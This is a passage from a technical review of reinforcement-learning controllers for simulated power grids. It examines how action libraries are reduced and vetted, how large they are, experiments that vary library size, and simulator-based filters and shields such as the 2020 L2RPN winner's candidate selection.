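| 14 substations, older version | 150 | 112 | – |
| 14 substations, sandbox version | 178 | – | 73 |
| 14 substations, Zetto and colleagues | 203 | 142 | 82 |
| 36 substations | 66,810 | – | 65,985 |
| 118 substations, 2020 version | 72,107 | – | – |
| 118 substations, 2022 version | 72,957 | – | – |

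Action counts for nominally the same grid differ because the sandbox version has an extra generator, software versions vary, and some researchers count leaving a substation alone as an action. Subramanian and colleagues' 112 arrangements include seven that are the only one permitted at their substation. Manczak and colleagues dropped those seven and added a single "do nothing" action, which gives their hierarchical controller 106 actions. The N-0 rule may therefore cause an optimality gap in that controller, in addition to any gap caused by its rule for when to act.

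A simple agent trained by Subramanian and colleagues used far fewer than 112 arrangements. They trained it on a single difficult week and tested it on 1,000 weeks, with at least 14 attempts at each. It got through 965 of them at least once. In its best run for each of those weeks, it visited only nine of the more than 23 million possible arrangements of the whole grid, and nearly all its actions were at two substations. This suggests that a few actions can be enough in ordinary weeks on a small grid. The tests had no opponent, so they don't show what a sudden line loss would require.

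On the 36-substation grid, the N-1 reduction removes barely 1% of the actions. Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) found in *Managing power grids through topology actions* that more than 97.9% of the switching actions on that grid belong to one large substation. The N-1 rule excludes arrangements that leave a busbar with only one line, and these are rare when many lines meet at a substation. For instance, a substation with 14 lines and three other elements has 65,529 arrangements after symmetry reduction, and the rule excludes 112 of them.

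These rules only protect connections. De Mol and colleagues call what their rule provides "structural N-1 security", which is weaker than ordinary N-1 security. If one of two lines on a busbar fails, the generator there stays connected, but the remaining line may overload. The rules also apply to each substation separately. Two arrangements at different substations that are each acceptable alone can together split the grid into islands, and Subramanian and colleagues left such combinations out of their rules.

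### How much of the action space controllers keep

Structural rules hardly shorten the list of actions on a large grid, so most teams cut it much further. According to van der Sar and colleagues, controllers usually keep 0.3% to 1.6% of the substation actions (about 200 to 1,100) on the 36-substation grid, and 0.4% to 2.8% (about 300 to 2,000) on the 118-substation grid. On the 14-substation grid, several teams kept every action that passed the N-0 or N-1 rule, although one team cut the list to nine.

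A few successful controllers did without a short fixed list:

- SMAAC, which won the spring 2020 competition on 36 substations, kept 66,674 actions, or 99.8%. Its network describes the arrangement it wants, element by element, so the number of outputs grows with the number of elements instead of the number of arrangements.
- The team that came third in 2022 drew 1,000 random combinations of line switching and redispatch whenever the grid was in danger, simulated them and took the best. Its agent learned nothing in advance and never rearranged a substation.
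- The team that came third in 2021 used tree search, which simulates branching sequences of actions, and kept the original action space so as not to lose useful actions. A year later it won with a list of 2,000. It had also added a controller for redispatch, and the grid was different, so the shorter list may not be what made the difference.

The case of SMAAC shows that a different network design can make learning feasible without a short library.

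The size of a library also understates what the whole controller can do, because the survey counts only the actions available to the learned agent. Someone who reviewed only the library would miss the controller's other actions. Most controllers for the larger grids reconnect lines by a fixed rule, many return substations to their original arrangement when the grid is calm, and some can redispatch power stations.

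Several controllers reuse action libraries from earlier ones. A Huawei team that came second in the 2020 competition track with an opponent used a list of 208 actions. The 2021 runner-up used the same list, which also became the core of a later list of 508. Two later controllers reuse the 2022 winner's 2,000 actions. If a reused list lacks an action that matters in a rare fault, the later controllers will lack it too unless their designers happen to add it.

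### What "vetted" means in each method

Van der Sar and colleagues distinguish seven methods of reducing the action space. The methods differ in what a designer knows about the actions that are kept.

| Method | Which actions stay | What this establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry reduction | All except duplicates and those that strand a load or generator | No element loses its connection at that substation |
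| N-0 reduction | Those with at least two elements, including a line, on each busbar in use | No line sits alone on a busbar |
| N-1 reduction | Those with at least two lines on each busbar in use | Losing one line does not immediately strand a load or generator |
| Mask reduction | All those at substations above a certain size | Nothing about the individual action |
| Greedy reduction | Those that a simulated search picks most often | The action often gave the lowest loading one step ahead |
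| Expert reduction | Those that specialists select | Someone judged the action useful |
| Stable-topology reduction | Those after which the grid tends to stay stable | The grid usually stayed stable for a while in simulation |

SMAAC used a fixed rule called mask reduction to leave out small substations. Despite its name, the rule is not an action mask that changes from state to state.

Greedy reduction is the most common method on the larger grids. Lehna and colleagues describe how the Huawei team used it. A program called the Teacher ran simulated scenarios, and when the highest line loading passed 0.925, it simulated all 66,918 switching actions in that version of the grid. It then carried out and recorded the action with the lowest predicted loading. After many scenarios, the designers sorted the recorded actions by frequency and chose a cutoff by hand. They got 146 actions from a search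 under normal conditions and another 62 from a search in which they disconnected important lines.

The frequency criterion can remove rare but essential actions that the search found. Suppose the Teacher records 10,000 decisions, and 0.1% of them involve a particular fault that only one action resolves. That action appears ten times. An action that is marginally the best in 1% of ordinary overloads appears about 100 times and ranks far above it, even if many other actions would have done almost as well. Van der Sar and colleagues note that greedy selection can also drop actions that only help in combination with others.

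It can be hard to reconstruct how a team made its final choice of actions. *PowRL* (2022), a typical case, reports that extensive simulations reduced nearly 70,000 actions to the 240 that "appeared to have most impact on network control", but it does not define impact. Reductions based on expert judgment are even harder to check, because the experts' experience may itself come from greedy simulations. In 2020, one team chose 200 actions from experience and added 100 at random.

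Stable-topology reduction selects actions for their longer-term effect on grid stability. For one 2024 controller, each action was tested many times, and a test counted as a success if the grid stayed stable for at least four steps, or 20 minutes. The 1,080 actions with the highest success rates were kept. Marchesini and colleagues rate actions by how many steps of an episode pass without a collapse, and make more actions available at higher difficulty levels of their benchmark. A harmless action can score well on such measures even if it would not relieve an overload. Greedy reduction has the opposite bias, favouring actions that bring immediate relief regardless of what follows.

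It is even harder to say what the designers vetted when their library contains "change" actions, one of the two kinds of switching action in Grid2Op. The other kind, a "set" action, specifies the final arrangement of a substation, for example "line 3 and the load on busbar 2". A change action moves chosen elements to whichever busbar they are not on. If line 3 is on busbar 1, "change line 3" moves it to busbar 2, and repeating the action moves it back. The result depends on the arrangement at that moment, so simulating a change action from one arrangement does not vet it from another. The Huawei team's 208 actions are change actions.

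None of the seven methods solves a safety game, so none proves that the controller will always have a safe option in the library. The structural rules guarantee a limited property of each arrangement, and the other methods mostly select actions that perform well in simulation. Calling such a list "safe actions" therefore overstates what the selection process established.

### Adding actions that withstand a line loss

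Lehna and colleagues tried to prepare the Huawei team's library for unexpected line failures. Their N-1 Teacher simulates every switching action together with the disconnection of each line in a chosen set, one line at a time. For each action it keeps the worst result, and then picks the action whose worst result is lowest:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\max_{l}\;\hat\rho_{\max}(a,l),$$

where $\hat\rho_{\max}(a,l)$ is the highest predicted loading on the grid after action $a$ and the loss of line $l$.

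Suppose action A would lower the highest loading to 0.85 and action B to 0.92, but the next line failure would raise it to 1.20 after A and only 0.98 after B. The ordinary Teacher picks A and the N-1 Teacher picks B. The N-1 Teacher's check is a much better test of resilience than counting lines on busbars, because it includes the overloads. However, with ten possible line losses, checking all 66,918 actions takes about 670,000 simulations per situation, so the researchers recommend using expert knowledge to limit the set of lines.

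The search enlarged the library from 208 to 508 actions. Van der Sar and colleagues compare the resulting agent's score of 49.12 with the original team's 46.89, but the first figure is an average over 30 random seeds and the second is a competition result. Lehna and colleagues' own experiment gives a fairer comparison because they ran each agent on the competition's 24 test scenarios with the same 30 seeds.

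| Agent | Actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule-based agent | 208 | 38.44 |
| With N-1 actions and N-1 search | 508 | 41.88 |
| Also returning to the original topology | 508 | 48.90 |
| Learned agent, also returning to the original topology | 508 | 49.12 |

The N-1 step raised the score by 3.4 points (p = 0.002). Part of that gain may come from a change in how the agent chose actions, since it also began to prioritise N-1 actions and judge them by their worst case. A rule unrelated to line losses raised the score by twice as much. Whenever the highest loading fell below 0.8, the agent returned an altered substation to its original arrangement if this did better in simulation.

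The learned agent decided faster than the rule-based agent with the same library and rules, but it scored no better, as the 0.2-point difference was well within chance. Lehna and colleagues suggest that success depends heavily on having the right set of actions. Their results are compatible with that, but the large gain from the return rule shows that what a controller does between emergencies also matters.

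In a randomly chosen run, the original agent took more than 80% of its actions at only five substations, while the agents with the larger library spread theirs more widely. The opponent in these tests attacks only ten known lines, and a library prepared for those ten may be less useful when a different line fails.

The team that won the 2023 competition built its library by combining three searches, one for ordinary overloads, one for attacks on lines and one for actions that limit the damage of a possible attack. The library has 1,516 actions for the 118-substation grid.

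### Adding target topologies

The second attempt kept the same list of substation actions and added combinations of them. In *HUGO*, Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2024) searched for target topologies, which are complete arrangements of all the substations on a grid. They reasoned that some arrangements are more robust than others, and that a controller should move towards a robust one before an emergency develops. This could help when the usual arrangement is unavailable, for example because a line is out of service.

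To find them, the researchers let a greedy agent run the 118-substation grid with 2,030 substation actions: the 2,000 from the 2022 winner and 30 that experts at RTE had selected. They counted how long the agent was content to leave each arrangement alone, and kept the 500 with the highest counts. The finished controller works in bands:

- Above a loading of 0.95, a learned agent picks a single substation action.
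- Between 0.85 and 0.95, the controller simulates the target topologies. If it finds one with a predicted loading below 0.85, it carries out the necessary substation actions one after another.
- Below 0.8, it returns substations to their original arrangement where possible.

The tests covered 52 simulated weeks of 2,016 steps each, with 20 random seeds and an opponent. Because the new controller starts to act at a threshold of 0.85, which is lower than the old agent's, the tests also included a version of the old agent trained with that threshold.

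| Agent | Average score | Median survival, all runs | Median of the scenario medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 229 | 383 |
| Learned agent, threshold 0.95 | 37.13 | 988 | 1,160 |
| Learned agent, threshold 0.85 | 33.07 | 806 | 968 |
| With target topologies | 41.26 | 1,232 | 1,436 |

Median survival rose from 1,160 to 1,436 steps in the original paper, though the survey reports these figures as means. The researchers took the median of the 20 runs for each week, then the median of those 52 values. The average score also rose by about four points (p = 0.002). Acting earlier can't explain the improvement, because the old agent did worse with the lower threshold.

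This is fairly strong evidence that a controller can gain from the same substation actions when it can plan towards a combination of them. It is weaker evidence about long sequences, because nearly all of the 50 target topologies the controller used most differ from the original arrangement at only one or two substations, and only one differs at four. The search selected arrangements in which a greedy agent spent a lot of time, so an arrangement that helps only after an unusual combination of failures would seldom be included.

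### Drawing up a new shortlist in every state

In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) question the use of fixed libraries because precomputed lists take a lot of computation to produce, work for only one grid, and may miss useful actions when conditions differ from those the designers simulated. They could not reuse the 2023 winner's library on other grids without repeating the search that produced it.

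Their own controller starts from the full list each time the grid is in danger. A neural network predicts the highest line loading that each permitted action would produce, and the controller keeps the 512 actions with the lowest predictions. A policy trained with PPO then chooses among them, favoring those with low predicted loading. On the 36-substation grid, a decision took 0.9 milliseconds on average, compared with 184 milliseconds for a greedy agent that simulated the candidates.

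On that grid the controller survived 28% longer than PPO without the shortlist. On 118 substations it lasted 435 steps on average, compared with 113 for PPO and 718 for the 2023 winner's agent, which uses a precomputed library. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed library, because the winner's agent also has many other specialised rules. Dogoulis and Cordy attribute part of the gap to limiting their controller to one switching action per step, when the benchmark allows several. Each result also comes from only five test weeks.

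A shortlist that changes with the state can include an action that a fixed library would omit because it is rarely useful. Actions are still ranked by their effect one step ahead, so an action that helps only when followed by a second one may not be among the 512 selected. Engineers can review a fixed library of 500 actions before deployment, which is its main safety advantage, but they cannot do this for a shortlist that a neural network draws up minutes before an overload.

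## Grid experiments that vary the size of the library

Measuring what a controller loses with a smaller library requires changing the library's size while keeping the rest of the controller the same. Van der Sar and colleagues did this on the 14-substation grid, giving the same agents libraries of 178, 133, 73 and 9 switching actions and keeping the activation threshold at 0.95.

Each library is a subset of the one before. The first holds every arrangement left after symmetry reduction, and the next two apply the N-0 and N-1 rules. Damjanović, Pavić and colleagues (2022) selected the nine actions from the N-1 arrangements for their own controller. According to the survey, they kept actions that led to "desirable power network topologies" but did not document what that meant, so others cannot repeat the selection on another grid or check which situations it was meant to cover.

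The experiment used a greedy agent and PPO. Van der Sar and colleagues trained five PPO agents per library, each with a different random seed and 100,000 simulator interactions, and averaged their results. They also trained a second set of PPO agents against an opponent. All tests used episodes the agents had not seen in training, and the reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 100 episodes.

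### Ordinary conditions

The table shows the results without an opponent.

| Library | Greedy: steps survived | PPO: steps survived | Greedy: distinct actions used | PPO: distinct actions used | Greedy: time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 | 100% | 85.7% | 90 | 43 | 488 ms |
| 133 | 100% | 87.3% | 65 | 28 | 370 ms |
| 73 | 99.7% | 77.9% | 52 | 35 | 210 ms |
| 9 | 52.1% | 56.2% | 8 | 5 | 32 ms |

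The greedy agent is the better of the two for measuring the effect of missing actions, because it doesn't learn and so isn't affected by easier training. It completed all of the episodes with 178 actions and 98% of them with 73. The best possible policy for the 73 actions must survive at least as long as the greedy agent did. In these tests, the optimality gap, measured in steps survived, is therefore at most 0.3 percentage points for the 73-action library and zero for the 133-action library.

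With nine actions, the greedy agent completed only 19% of the episodes but still lasted more than twice as long as the do-nothing agent. Only the list of actions changed, so the missing actions caused the fall from 99.7% to 52.1%.

A better policy might do more with the same nine actions, so this fall does not measure the optimality gap. PPO did slightly better with them than the greedy agent. According to the survey, Damjanović and colleagues' controller, a variant of the deep Q-network, survived 82% of the steps in their tests. Their test episodes and settings may have differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. But if 82% is close to what the nine actions allow, much of the greedy agent's loss came from using them shortsightedly.

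The greedy agent's computing time was nearly proportional to the size of the library, at roughly 3 milliseconds per action. Reducing the library from 133 actions to 73 cut computing time by 43% and lowered survival by 0.3 points, which looks like a good trade-off. PPO took between 2 and 5 milliseconds with every library, so for a trained policy on a grid of this size, any benefit of a smaller library has to come from training.

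### Easier learning or chance

PPO survived slightly longer with 133 actions than with 178, and it completed 79% of episodes instead of 75%. The greedy agent survived every step with either list, so the 45 removed actions were not needed for survival. PPO's 1.6-point rise in survival time must come from easier learning or from chance.

Based on an appendix to the survey, chance, or at least the choice of settings, seems the more likely explanation. Van der Sar and colleagues changed two of PPO's settings and repeated the training. They added a small bonus for random behaviour and used 15 passes over each batch of data instead of 5. The agents trained against the opponent also used these alternative settings. The table shows the share of steps each set of agents survived in tests without an opponent.

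| Library | Standard settings | Alternative settings | Alternative settings, trained against the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 178 | 85.7% | 95.1% | 61.7% |
| 133 | 87.3% | 84.5% | 57.9% |
| 73 | 77.9% | 94.0% | 43.4% |
| 9 | 56.2% | 47.4% | 41.9% |

Under the alternative settings, the full list came first and the 133-action library fell to third, more than ten points behind. The full list also came first among the agents trained against the opponent. Only the nine-action library kept the same rank in all three columns, finishing last in each.

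The 73-action library shows even more clearly that these figures do not measure the library alone, because its score moved by 16 points when the settings changed. The greedy agent had survived 99.7% of the steps with the same actions, so PPO's 77.9% under the standard settings reflects a learning shortfall of about 22 points. With 133 actions, the shortfall was about 13 points. Under those settings, cutting the list from 133 actions to 73 therefore made learning harder, contrary to the usual argument for a short list. An imperfect policy may do better with a long list that contains many nearly equivalent actions, although the experiment did not test this.

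Other design choices mattered more than cutting the library from 178 actions to 133. With the standard settings and 133 actions, PPO's survival rose from 87.3% to 96.0% when the agent saw only the line loadings instead of a fuller description of the grid. Raising the activation threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 similarly increased survival, to 97.1%. Anyone who compares two libraries under a single group of settings could easily mistake an effect of tuning for an effect of the library.

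### How many actions the agents used

The PPO agents that observed only line loadings survived 96% of the steps, and each used only about 12 of the 133 available actions. Van der Sar and colleagues then combined the best settings from their separate experiments in one agent, which survived 96.9% of the steps using an average of seven distinct actions.

An agent using seven actions it had selected itself survived far longer than one using the nine on the undocumented list. The combined agent also followed rules for disconnecting overloaded lines and returning substations to their original arrangement. The agents that saw only line loadings had no such rules, so they are the fairer comparison. As in Subramanian and colleagues' tests, a very short list could apparently be enough in ordinary conditions on this grid if it contained the right actions.

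Building a library directly from that observation would be risky. The counts are averages over separately trained agents, which may have relied on different actions. The tests also included no line attacks, so they do not show which actions a rare fault would require.

Van der Sar and colleagues suggest a more cautious way to shorten the list. With 133 actions, and again with 73, the greedy agent changed only five of the 14 substations, numbers 1, 3, 4, 5 and 8. With the full list it changed ten substations but did not survive any longer. A library that covers only these five substations might therefore be enough, and it would keep alternative actions at each one. The nine-action library gave the greedy agent only three substations to change.

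### Survival under line attacks

The results look quite different when an opponent disconnects lines. The next table gives the share of steps survived and, in brackets, the share of steps with an overload.

| Library | Greedy | PPO | PPO trained against the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 178 | 9.6% (1.3%) | 4.7% (0.7%) | 6.2% (0.7%) |
| 133 | 9.0% (1.2%) | 4.7% (0.6%) | 5.7% (0.7%) |
| 73 | 9.3% (1.7%) | 4.5% (1.8%) | 6.7% (0.9%) |
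| 9 | 9.9% (0.9%) | 5.4% (1.6%) | 6.9% (1.1%) |

Under attack, every agent survived longest with the nine-action library. In ordinary operation, the same library cut the greedy agent's survival time by nearly half. These results appear to contradict Malik's expectation that a fixed list does most harm in unusual conditions.

Van der Sar and colleagues conclude that the nine actions are more robust and therefore help when lines fail. The only documented reason to expect this is that the nine satisfy the N-1 rule, but so do all 73 actions in the next larger library. With those 73, the greedy agent and PPO did slightly worse than with the full list, and only the agents trained against the opponent did better. If the nine actions are especially robust, the reason must lie in the undocumented part of the selection.

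Removing actions cannot make better control possible. With 178 actions to choose from, the greedy agent can always find one whose predicted loading is at least as low as the best in the smaller set of nine. If it still fails sooner, either its one-step rule chose actions that led to worse results later, or the difference is due to chance.

Chance could easily account for the greedy agent's lead of 0.4 points, which is less than three hours of a 28-day episode. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, the standard deviation of survival times is about equal to their mean, so a mean of 9.5% over 100 episodes has a standard error of about one point. The learned agents' figures are less noisy because they average five training runs. The agreement between all three columns is some evidence of a real effect, but the lead is small, at most 1.2 points.

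For the learned agents, the more plausible explanation is that nine actions are easier to learn. Van der Sar and colleagues also tuned an agent for the test with the opponent and trained it for 500,000 interactions. It survived 8.6% of the steps with nine actions and 8.4% with 133, so longer training and better settings removed most of the smaller library's advantage. Training with 133 actions took twice as long as with nine.

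The tuned agent also spent 1.3% of its steps with an overloaded line when it had nine actions, compared with 0.7% when it had 133. An operator who cares about equipment as well as blackouts might well prefer the larger library. The untuned learned agents showed the same pattern, but the greedy agent had fewer overloads with nine actions than with any other library.

### A test too hard to reveal missing actions

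No agent completed an episode against the opponent, and none lasted more than about 2.8 days on average. Van der Sar and colleagues acknowledge that the opponent may be too severe. They cite de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), who attacked only a selected group of lines because they found that disabling some lines makes the grid almost entirely inoperable.

A test this severe can hide a serious weakness in a library. If half of all attacks bring down the grid whatever the agent does, an agent with every useful action fails at the second attack on average. If its library lacked the remedy for another 1% of attacks, that average would fall only to about 1.96. A survival rate of 9.5% would drop by 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to detect in 100 episodes. If every attack were survivable, the agent with every useful action would never fail, while the agent with the incomplete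 library would fail at the hundredth attack on average.

The attacks were also a regular part of the test, and the agents trained against the opponent had faced them throughout training, so the attacks are a poor model of a rare fault. The results do show that a short list of actions is not always worse when lines fail. They do not show whether the nine actions include the remedy in emergencies that have one.

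Researchers could test that directly by collecting the states that follow each attack, searching the full list for actions that save the grid, and counting how many of these states the library can also save. A full search is practical on a grid this small. At the greedy agent's speed, simulating all 178 actions takes half a second, and simulating all 31,684 two-action sequences takes about a minute and a half.

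### Larger grids

Van der Sar and colleagues suggest that larger grids may not need extensive experiments with action spaces, because agents facing an opponent benefit from small, robust libraries. The evidence is too limited to support this. Their nine actions are 5% of the full list, while the Huawei team's 208 actions are only 0.3% of the list for 36 substations. The nine-action library also did badly in ordinary operation, which is most of a grid controller's work.

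The RL2Grid benchmark includes action libraries of increasing size for larger grids. For the 36-substation grid, Marchesini and colleagues define five levels with 50, 302, 1,829, 11,071 and 66,978 actions, each about six times as large as the previous one. The levels for the 118-substation grid are similar and end at more than 72,000 actions. The researchers filled the levels from the top of their survival ranking, which is a poor guide to which actions would relieve an emergency.

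The table shows the benchmark's final survival rates at the 50-action level for PPO alone and with two hand-written rules. The idle rule sets an activation threshold of 0.95, and the restoring rule also returns substations to their original arrangement when the grid is calm.

| Grid | Share of all actions in the library | PPO alone | With the idle rule | With the restoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
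| 14 substations | 24% | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, with opponent | 0.07% | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, no opponent | 0.07% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, with opponent and batteries | 0.07% | 4% | 18% | 28% |

With a list of 50 actions, the controller kept the small grid running for almost a full month but the larger ones for little more than a week. The opponent can't fully explain the shorter survival, because survival was just as poor on the 118-substation grid without one. The scores could be low because 50 actions out of 70,000 leave out many useful ones or because the larger grids are harder to learn, and these results cannot separate the two explanations.

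The restoring rule also complicates the comparison of library sizes. It raised PPO's survival on the 36-substation grid from 17% to 29%, a larger gain than any change of library produced in the tests with an opponent on the small grid. The rule also lets the complete controller take switching actions outside the agent's library of 50.

Marchesini and colleagues also trained agents on longer lists, up to nearly 12,000 actions, and present those results as training curves. They left out the full lists because of the computing demands and the agents' limited performance. Every run was limited to 48 hours, and some methods completed far fewer training steps than others. A poor result with a long list could therefore mean that the agent needed more training.

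Running a greedy agent at every library size would help, as it did on the 14-substation grid. If survival rose steadily with library size, missing actions would be a likely cause of the low scores. At the speed measured on the 14-substation grid, the agent would need about half a minute to go through 11,071 actions. It would need somewhat longer on a larger grid, where each simulation is slower, but would still finish within a five-minute step.

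Dividing control among several agents also avoids giving one agent an enormous list of actions. Marchesini et al. (2026), in *MARL2Grid-TR*, built a benchmark for this approach and found that current multi-agent methods struggle under its realistic conditions, so there is still reason to shorten the list.

### A learned controller against a look-up table

Grid operators already use a much stricter kind of library than any of these: a look-up table that lists a few prepared responses and fixes when to use each one. In *Real-time Security Margin Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hagmar, Eriksson and Le compared such a table with a controller trained with PPO on the simulated Nordic32 grid.

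The controller's preventive task was to maintain a security margin of at least 30 MW. This margin was the extra power that the grid could carry between two regions and still remain stable after losing one particular generator. A negative margin meant that the grid was already insecure. The controller could switch on any of five capacitors, which support the voltage, and could shift any amount of power by reducing demand in one region and raising generation in another. It lost 3 points for each capacitor it used, 0.1 for each megawatt it shifted, and about 50, depending on the margin, for each step in which it missed the target.

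The learned controller could combine any of the 32 capacitor settings with any shift in power. The table had only seven responses, including doing nothing, each assigned to a range of margins, so it could overcorrect near the boundaries between ranges. At a margin of −199 MW, it prescribed a shift of 200 MW and three capacitors, for a penalty of 29 points. At −201 MW, it prescribed 350 MW and the same capacitors, for a penalty of 44 points. A final margin of 30 MW was enough, but the table left an average of 199 MW and the learned controller left 72 MW.

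Hagmar and colleagues report that the learned controller scored much better in all three of their tests, which had 100 episodes each. But they subtracted 50 points per episode from the table's score, because an operator must calculate the margin before consulting the table, whereas the learned controller acts directly on measurements. The last column excludes that penalty.

| Test | Learned controller | Look-up table, as reported | Look-up table without the penalty |
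|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | −42.0 | −105.2 | −55.2 |
| Wider range of demand and generation | −40.0 | −99.8 | −49.8 |
| Noisy measurements | −67.0 | −105.2 | −55.2 |

Some penalty for the delay is reasonable, but this one makes up about half of the table's total cost and applies even to episodes in which the grid was secure from the start. Hagmar and colleagues note that preventive control is less urgent than emergency control, because the grid generally remains stable while the operator restores the margin. Without the penalty, the learned controller's advantage shrinks to 10 to 13 points in the first two tests, and the table does better in the third.

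The third test added random errors of about 0.5% to the measurements. The learned controller had not encountered such errors in training, and with them it often needed several attempts to restore the margin. The table scored the same with and without the errors, so they apparently did not affect the margin it relied on. In a real control room, faulty measurements would also distort the calculated margin, so the test may overstate the table's advantage.

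The set of responses in the table also affects the comparison. Hagmar and colleagues based these actions on the range the trained controller had found suitable, but describe the exact steps as somewhat arbitrary. A table with finer steps would probably have wasted less. The learned controller had both a wider choice of actions and a more flexible rule for choosing among them, so its advantage in the first two tests could come from either. Training a controller to choose among the table's seven responses would have separated the two effects.

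## Grid experiments that filter actions before execution

The experiments above changed the list of actions a controller could choose from. Other researchers use a simulator or a trained network to compare several actions after the policy makes a proposal and before the controller acts. In the 2020 L2RPN competition, all ten leading teams in each track used the simulator this way, according to Marot and colleagues. The Baidu team, which won both tracks, also trained its policy to supply candidate actions for the simulator.

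### How the 2020 winner chose an action

Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management*, describe Baidu's method. Each decision has three steps:

1. A neural network gives every action a probability, and the $K=100$ most probable actions become the candidates.
2. The simulator predicts the result of each candidate one step ahead. The controller discards those that break the grid's rules, for example by cutting off a customer.
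3. The controller carries out the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted maximum line loading.

If $A_K(s)$ is the set of candidates that pass the second step, the executed action is

$$a_t=\arg\min_{a\in A_K(s_t)}\ \max_{\ell}\ \hat\rho_\ell(s_t,a),$$

where $\hat\rho_\ell(s_t,a)$ is the predicted loading of line $\ell$.

The controller uses the predicted loading to rank candidates, not to reject them. If every legal candidate would leave some line overloaded, it carries out the one with the smallest overload. The method therefore enforces the grid's operating rules but does not guarantee that lines stay below their limits. It also needs at least one legal candidate. Zhou and colleagues note that the simulator's forecast may differ from what happens.

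With $K=1$, the policy alone determines the action. If $K$ covers every action, the policy has no influence and the controller becomes the greedy agent. The competition gave agents 30 minutes of computing time for 24 simulated weeks, which ruled out searching every action. At the 3 milliseconds per simulation that van der Sar and colleagues measured on a smaller grid, 30 minutes would allow only nine full searches of the 66,918 switching actions in the first track.

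### Training a policy through a filter

The filter makes the policy hard to train. Suppose $K$ is 2 and the policy gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The simulator predicts maximum loadings of 0.82, 0.90 and 0.95, so the filter picks A, but A causes a blackout an hour later and B does not. If the policy raised the probability of B to 60%, the filter would still pick A as long as A remained the second most probable action. The filter would pick B only if the policy ranked A below C, so that A was no longer a candidate.

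Backpropagation, the usual way to train a neural network, relies on how the return responds to a very small change in the network's parameters. Here a small change usually leaves the candidates the same, so the return stays constant until C overtakes A, when it jumps. The simulator also provides no derivatives for computing a training signal for the policy.

Zhou and colleagues therefore used evolution strategies, which need only the total return of each episode. The training program makes $n$ copies of the policy, adds random noise to the parameters of each, and lets every copy run the grid with the filter in place. If copy $i$ has noise $\varepsilon_i$ (scaled by $\sigma$) and earns return $r_i$, the parameters $\theta$ change by

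$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. Suppose two copies differ in one parameter, with noise of +1 and −1, and earn 60 and 40. For $\sigma=0.1$ the estimated slope is $(60-40)/(2\times0.1)=100$, so the parameter goes up.

The policy needed around a hundred updates, each using 10,000 simulated episodes and about an hour on 500 processors. The total was roughly a million episodes over four days.

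Performance rose steadily with the number of candidates, $K$. With one candidate, the agent did about as well as earlier learning methods. Zhou and colleagues then gave 100 candidates to policies trained with different values of $K$, and those trained with more candidates did better. They conclude that the policy learns to propose better candidates. Alternatively, a policy trained with $K=1$ may have learned only which action to put first, so its other 99 candidates are more or less arbitrary. Under either explanation, it helps to train a policy with the filter it will have in operation.

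The competition history also suggests that Baidu's training method mattered. According to Marot and colleagues, Baidu's agent and those of two other leading teams stalled at around 45 points in the first track. Baidu's agent passed that level only ten days before the end, after the team introduced evolutionary training, and finished with 59.26 points, ahead of Huawei's 46.89.

The second track was much closer. Zhou and colleagues report scores of 25.53 for the winner and 24.66 for the runner-up, which was the expert system with 200 switching actions and no learning. Those scores are exactly half of the 51.06 and 49.32 that the organisers published. The scores of the next three teams differ by the same factor, so the two papers apparently used different scales.

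The filter still chooses greedily among the candidates, so it will seldom take the first step of a two-step remedy if that step raises the loading before the second lowers it.

### A separate list for particular outages

Van der Sar and colleagues report that Baidu's agent chose from a library of 732 actions for the first track, about 1% of all 66,918. It used 500 by default and the other 232 only when particular lines were disconnected. How the team selected the actions is undocumented.

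A separate list reserves a place for the remedy for a rare fault, which in greedy reduction has to compete with actions that are slightly useful every day. People can still review both lists in advance and check the exceptional actions in the situations they are intended for. But the designers have to foresee which outages need their own list. No published test measures the contribution of the 232 actions separately from that of the rest of the agent.

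The winner of the 2021 competition apparently reused this library and Baidu's trained network, and added more fallbacks. When no single switching action solved the problem, the agent tried sequences of actions. If those didn't work either, it adjusted power stations, and if the grid was about to fail, it simulated disconnecting lines.

### A shield over a library of line disconnections

Malik uses a far shorter list of actions, made up of single-line disconnections and "do nothing". The shield's only fallback is "do nothing". Malik trained the policy on the 14-substation grid, then tested it on that grid and, without retraining, on a larger one. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps.

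The experiments compare a plain policy with one that Malik calls hierarchical, each with and without a shield. The peak in the table is the highest line loading in an episode, averaged over episodes.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, normal | Plain | 164.3 | 0.92 | – |
| 14 substations, normal | Plain with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | – |
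| 14 substations, forced outage | Plain | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 14 substations, forced outage | Plain with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| 14 substations, forced outage | Hierarchical with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Plain | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | Plain with shield | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical with shield | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

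After a forced outage, the shield tripled the plain policy's survival time, and the hierarchical controller with a shield completed all 20 episodes. Malik concludes that neither a hierarchy nor a shield is enough alone, and that combining them makes the controller safe regardless of the quality of its policy.

The plain policy with a shield is a counterexample to the claim about policy quality. After an outage, its peak loading averaged 1.14, well above the limit, and it survived only 158 steps on average, so some episodes ended early even though the shield was running.

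The fallback helps explain this. Suppose an outage raises a line's loading to 1.20, and disconnecting another line would lower it to 1.05. That is still above the threshold of 0.98, so the shield blocks the action and falls back to doing nothing, which leaves the loading at 1.20. Baidu's filter would take the action if no candidate did better, because it compares candidates with one another instead of with a fixed limit. Malik's library also has no action for reconnecting a line, so the controller cannot undo the outage when the line becomes available again.

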